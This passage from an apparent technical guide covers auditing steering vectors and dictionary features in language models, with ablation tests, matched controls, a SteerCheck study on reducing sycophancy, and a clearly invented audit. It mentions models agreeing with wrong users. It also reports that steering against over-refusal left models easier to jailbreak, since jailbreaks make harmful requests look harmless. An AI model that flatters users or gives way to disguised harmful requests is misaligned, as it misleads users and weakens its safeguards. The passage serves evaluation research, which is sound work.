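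To find out how much each feature contributes, the auditor sets its weight to zero, leaves the others alone and measures the behaviour again. If $B$ is the rate of the behaviour, the share of the effect lost without feature $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{B_{\text{all}} - B_{\text{without } i}}{B_{\text{all}} - B_{\text{none}}}$$

The choice looks bad if removing a supposedly central feature changes nothing, or if removing a supposedly minor one undoes most of the effect.

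Removing any feature may do some damage, so the auditor needs a baseline to compare the drop with. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets out a test for features that are supposed to detect grammatical errors. Removing them should affect ungrammatical sentences more than removing the same number of random features does, but the two removals should have about the same effect on well-formed sentences.

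*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the change in the target output by the average change in the other outputs. If the target drops by 6 and the others move by 0.5 on average, the ratio is 12, while a ratio near 1 would suggest general damage. An auditor could easily repeat a mistake in the paper's first steering test, which pushed a feature in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly zero, although the feature did have an effect in the other direction.

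The effect of removing a feature can also depend on the prompt's wording. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) repeated its removals with new places and objects in its prompts. The average effect fell only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.79 logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities), but the effects of individual features varied more.

If removing a feature changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter, because another feature may carry the same behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026) therefore steers with each feature separately, in both directions, instead of removing it. Features also interact, so the effects of removing them one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them all. An auditor should also steer with each feature alone, and remove suspicious features together. Researchers have removed features from their own combinations, singly or in groups,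 but auditing someone else's steering weights this way seems to be only a proposal.

### Comparing with control directions

A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's answers, so the auditor has to compare the combination of chosen features with other vectors of equal strength. Auditors usually use random directions, but these can be too weak a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that make a model carry out a simple word task. In Llama, the vector for the right task had an effect of 0.82, and none of four control vectors of the same length had an effect above 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three non-random controls had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. An auditor who tried only the random direction would have wrongly concluded that the Qwen vector was specific to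 its task.

A harder control is a vector built the same way for a rival concept. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses such pairs and finds that the rival vector works about as well as the intended one, so a developer who had tested only the intended vector might have reported success.

For dictionary features, the best control is probably another set of features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing three philosophical features filled recipes with placeholder words. They then suppressed five other sets of three, matched for overlap and total size. None of the resulting 360 answers contained the placeholder pattern, compared with 7 of 72 for the original set. But 8–54% of the other sets' answers broke down into loops or fragments, so only the placeholder pattern was specific to the philosophical features.

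### How SteerCheck works

Vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. SteerCheck instead matches vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{cv}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $p$ denotes the model's original predictions and $p_{cv}$ its predictions when steered with vector $v$ at strength $c$. The KL divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. For weak steering, $\kappa$ is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}c^2 k$, where $k$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to that direction. To reach $\kappa = 0.1$, a direction with $k = 2$ needs a strength of 0.32, while one with $k = 8$ needs only 0.16. If both had the same strength, $\kappa$ would be four times as large for the more sensitive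 direction.

The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose the neutral prompts, the number of tokens to measure and the target value of $\kappa$.
2. Set the strength of every vector, including the controls, on the neutral prompts alone. Nobody looks at the behaviour until all the strengths are final, so nobody can pick the strength that flatters the result.
3. Measure each control's cosine similarity with the vector under test, and plot its effect against that similarity.
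4. For controls built from the same examples as the vector, report how much of the vector's direction they keep.
5. Test each claim separately. A higher score, an advantage over the controls, a reversed effect from the reversed vector and better accuracy are different results.
6. Before concluding that a vector failed, plant directions with a known link to the behaviour and check that the test can detect them.

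A positive conclusion requires steps 1, 2, 3 and 5. Steps 4 and 6 protect against unfair negative ones.

### What SteerCheck found

Luo and colleagues applied the protocol to a difference-of-means vector that was supposed to make Qwen3 14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong). The vector raised the model's preference for the intended answer by an average of 4.23 logits over 128 questions. They compared the vector with 960 controls matched to nearly the same $\kappa$.

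| Controls (320 of each) | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls that beat the vector | Cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Same pairs of examples, with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The controls in the last row are similar to shuffled-label controls. For each pair, a coin flip determines whether the negative example is subtracted from the positive one or the reverse. Four of the 320 controls beat the vector, which gives a *p*-value of (1 + 4)/(1 + 320) = 0.016. The threshold, fixed in advance, was 0.01, so the vector failed this comparison.

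But all four controls had a cosine similarity between 0.80 and 0.93 with the vector being tested, so slightly altered copies of the vector had outperformed it. Luo and colleagues kept the failing verdict because they had fixed the rule beforehand, but they argue that it supports a much narrower conclusion than it seems to.

They also show how to predict this overlap without running the model. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the direction of the average difference, then the typical size of the cosine similarity is about

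$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. If every difference has a length of 5 and a component of 3 along the average direction, $A$ is 0.6. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the shared component and the total length of a random-sign average shrink at the same rate. For the sycophancy vector, $A$ was 0.61, and the measured spread was 0.58.

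The controls also show that many rather different directions produce most of the vector's effect, which makes it hard to claim that any one of them is the single direction for a concept. Controls with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect, and random directions had 26% on average. Reversing the vector gave −3.90, so the effect does depend on direction. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, for one behaviour at one layer.

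The average also hid failures on individual questions. At least seven of the 128 questions moved by 1.5 logits or more in the wrong direction, and the vector failed the worst-case test against all three kinds of control. However, nobody knows how often a good vector would pass that test.

The most revealing check used pairs of prompts about the same fact, one with a user who is wrong and one with a user who is right. Luo and colleagues tested two models with two ways of scoring answers. In all four cases, steering raised the score for correcting the wrong user, the number a developer would naturally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for agreeing with the user who was right. In those three cases, steering seems to have made the model more inclined to disagree with users rather than more truthful.

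Results on new data were also mixed. On questions built from a fact-checking dataset, the shift in preference carried over in only one of three models, and accuracy did not improve in any. Three people also rated freely written answers. By their ratings, steering helped DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct users who were wrong but had no clear effect on Qwen. The automatic judge agreed too poorly with the human raters to be used for the formal tests, so auditors may not be able to rely on language models as judges.

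Vectors for switching from English to French passed every SteerCheck comparison in both Qwen and DeepSeek, and a vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these passes held under slightly looser statistical assumptions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a clearer success with similar controls. Across 109 combinations of settings, its vectors shifted held-out behaviour by 0.124 on average, while controls matched by length, shuffled labels or disturbance on unrelated prompts stayed near zero. However, it drew only 20 controls of each kind per setting.

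Neither study tested dictionary features, but the strength matching would work unchanged for them because a weighted sum of features is also a vector. For an optimised combination, a natural control, so far only proposed, would be to run the same optimiser on shuffled labels and report the cosine similarity between the result and the original combination.

### Measuring off-target effects

The sycophancy example shows why an auditor should test behaviour close to the target as well as general ability. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé) uses "specificity" for the requirement that steering change only what it is supposed to, and divides it into three parts. *General specificity* means the model stays fluent and performs as well as before on unrelated tasks. *Control specificity* means it keeps related behaviour that should not change. *Robust specificity* means it still keeps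 this behaviour when the inputs change, for example under attack.

One study tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The goal was to stop the models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and steering mostly achieved it. The related behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful requests. The models kept their general ability with few exceptions, and they mostly still refused harmful requests asked plainly. But they became noticeably easier to jailbreak, even when the steering method was explicitly designed to preserve refusal.

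Goyal and Daumé suggest that a vector that makes a model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones, because a jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful request look more like those for a harmless one. They left out dictionary features because earlier results were poor, so the size of the problem for feature steering is unknown. But their explanation doesn't depend on how the vector was built, so an auditor should expect the same risk with feature steering.

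Goyal and Daumé surveyed twelve earlier works, of which most tested general ability, two tested related behaviour and none tested robustness. An auditor should write down in advance how much loss is acceptable on each of the three, and count any larger loss against the chosen features.

Fluency also needs a better test than the usual ones. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common detectors, which look for very short answers and repeated words, detected no breakdown in some settings where word variety had fallen to about a third of normal. In one such setting, most answers kept repeating the same phrases.

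An auditor with access to activations can also look for side effects that no benchmark covers. The auditor can count how many later features change for a given effect on the output, as Duan did, and look more closely where the count is high.

### Repeating with another dictionary

Finally, the auditor can ask whether the explanation depends on one particular dictionary. Matching features by direction is the usual approach, but two features can point the same way and fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares what happens when each one is removed. If removing a feature changes the model's output by $\delta$ and removing its match changes it by $\delta'$, the error is

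$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

summed over a set of inputs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so a match with the right kind of effect at half the size would just pass.

Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. Comparing what the two features add at their own layer correctly predicted whether a pair would pass in nearly 99% of cases or more, so an auditor could screen features that way and run the full test only on the important ones. Li used image models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on an optimised combination in a language model.

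If neither a matching feature nor a small group of features in the new dictionary reproduces the effect, the explanation depends on the dictionary, although the steering may still work. For an optimised combination of features, the auditor could also rerun the optimiser with the new dictionary and compare the two vectors and their effects.

Low agreement can come from the dictionaries rather than from the person who chose the features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the size of an SAE's weights. In a small language model, this raised the share of live features that reappeared across three training runs from under 2% to about 35%, but it also made about 90% of the features inactive. Among features that received a valid label, steering success rose from 6.3% to 13.0% of trials, but 115 of the 300 sampled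 features received no valid label. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from many training runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Developers who expect an audit could start from a dictionary like that.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, a company steers a customer-service model to admit when it doesn't know something. It says that it chose five features, four of which concern uncertainty, and that the fifth, "text in parentheses", is a harmless leftover that only affects formatting.

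The auditor writes 200 new questions that the model can't answer. The model responds that it can't answer in 20% of cases without steering and in 70% with all five features. The auditor then removes one feature at a time.

| Feature removed (invented data) | Weight | Admits not knowing | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of doubt | 4 | 66% | 8% |
| Limits of knowledge | 3 | 64% | 12% |
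| Requests for clarification | 2 | 69% | 2% |
| Medical caveats | 2 | 70% | 0% |
| Text in parentheses | 3 | 32% | 76% |

With 200 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the small drops could be noise, but the 38-point drop is too large to be. The auditor also steers with the parentheses feature alone and gets 58%, which shows that this feature works without the others.

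The auditor next runs 100 controls, each applying the same five weights to randomly chosen features, with strengths matched on neutral prompts. The best control reaches 35%, below the company's combination, so the *p*-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The combination passes this check because its effect is larger than that of equally strong steering with other features. The check doesn't test whether the company's explanation is right.

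The label "text in parentheses" also passes its test, predicting with 93% accuracy when the feature fires on new text. But the auditor then reads the steered answers and finds that many contain an aside such as "(I'm not certain of this)". Turning the feature up makes the model add parentheses, and in customer service the text inside them expresses uncertainty.

The auditor then tries 200 questions that the model can answer. Without steering, the model wrongly claims not to know on 5% of them. Steering with all five features raises this to 41%, but leaving out the parentheses feature lowers it to 8%. The parentheses feature, which the company called harmless, therefore causes most of the benefit and nearly all of the damage. The other four features are safer without it but much less effective, raising honest admissions from 20% to 32%.

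### Hand-picked and optimised choices

An auditor can check five hand-picked features by removing each one in turn, and one person can test all their labels in a day. Reproducing the choice is harder if nobody logged the search. In that case, the best remedy is to ignore the original results and test the final combination of features on new examples. This test is valid however many candidates the developer tried, as long as nobody changes the features after seeing the new data.

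When the weights were optimised, the auditor can rerun the search exactly, or with new seeds, new data or shuffled labels. This requires the developer to release the data, code and settings, and to say how many runs it tried before keeping one. A person chose the loss and the learning rate, and those choices can go unrecorded too.

Removing feature weights one at a time takes the most computation. For 65,000 features and 200 test questions, the model would have to write 13 million answers. If one feature produces most of the effect, the auditor can find it much faster by removing half of the features, checking whether the effect disappears, and then dividing the responsible half again, which takes at most 16 rounds. This method fails when the effect is spread over thousands of small weights or depends on interactions between the halves. The auditor can then still test what the combination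 does, but can't check an explanation of it feature by feature.
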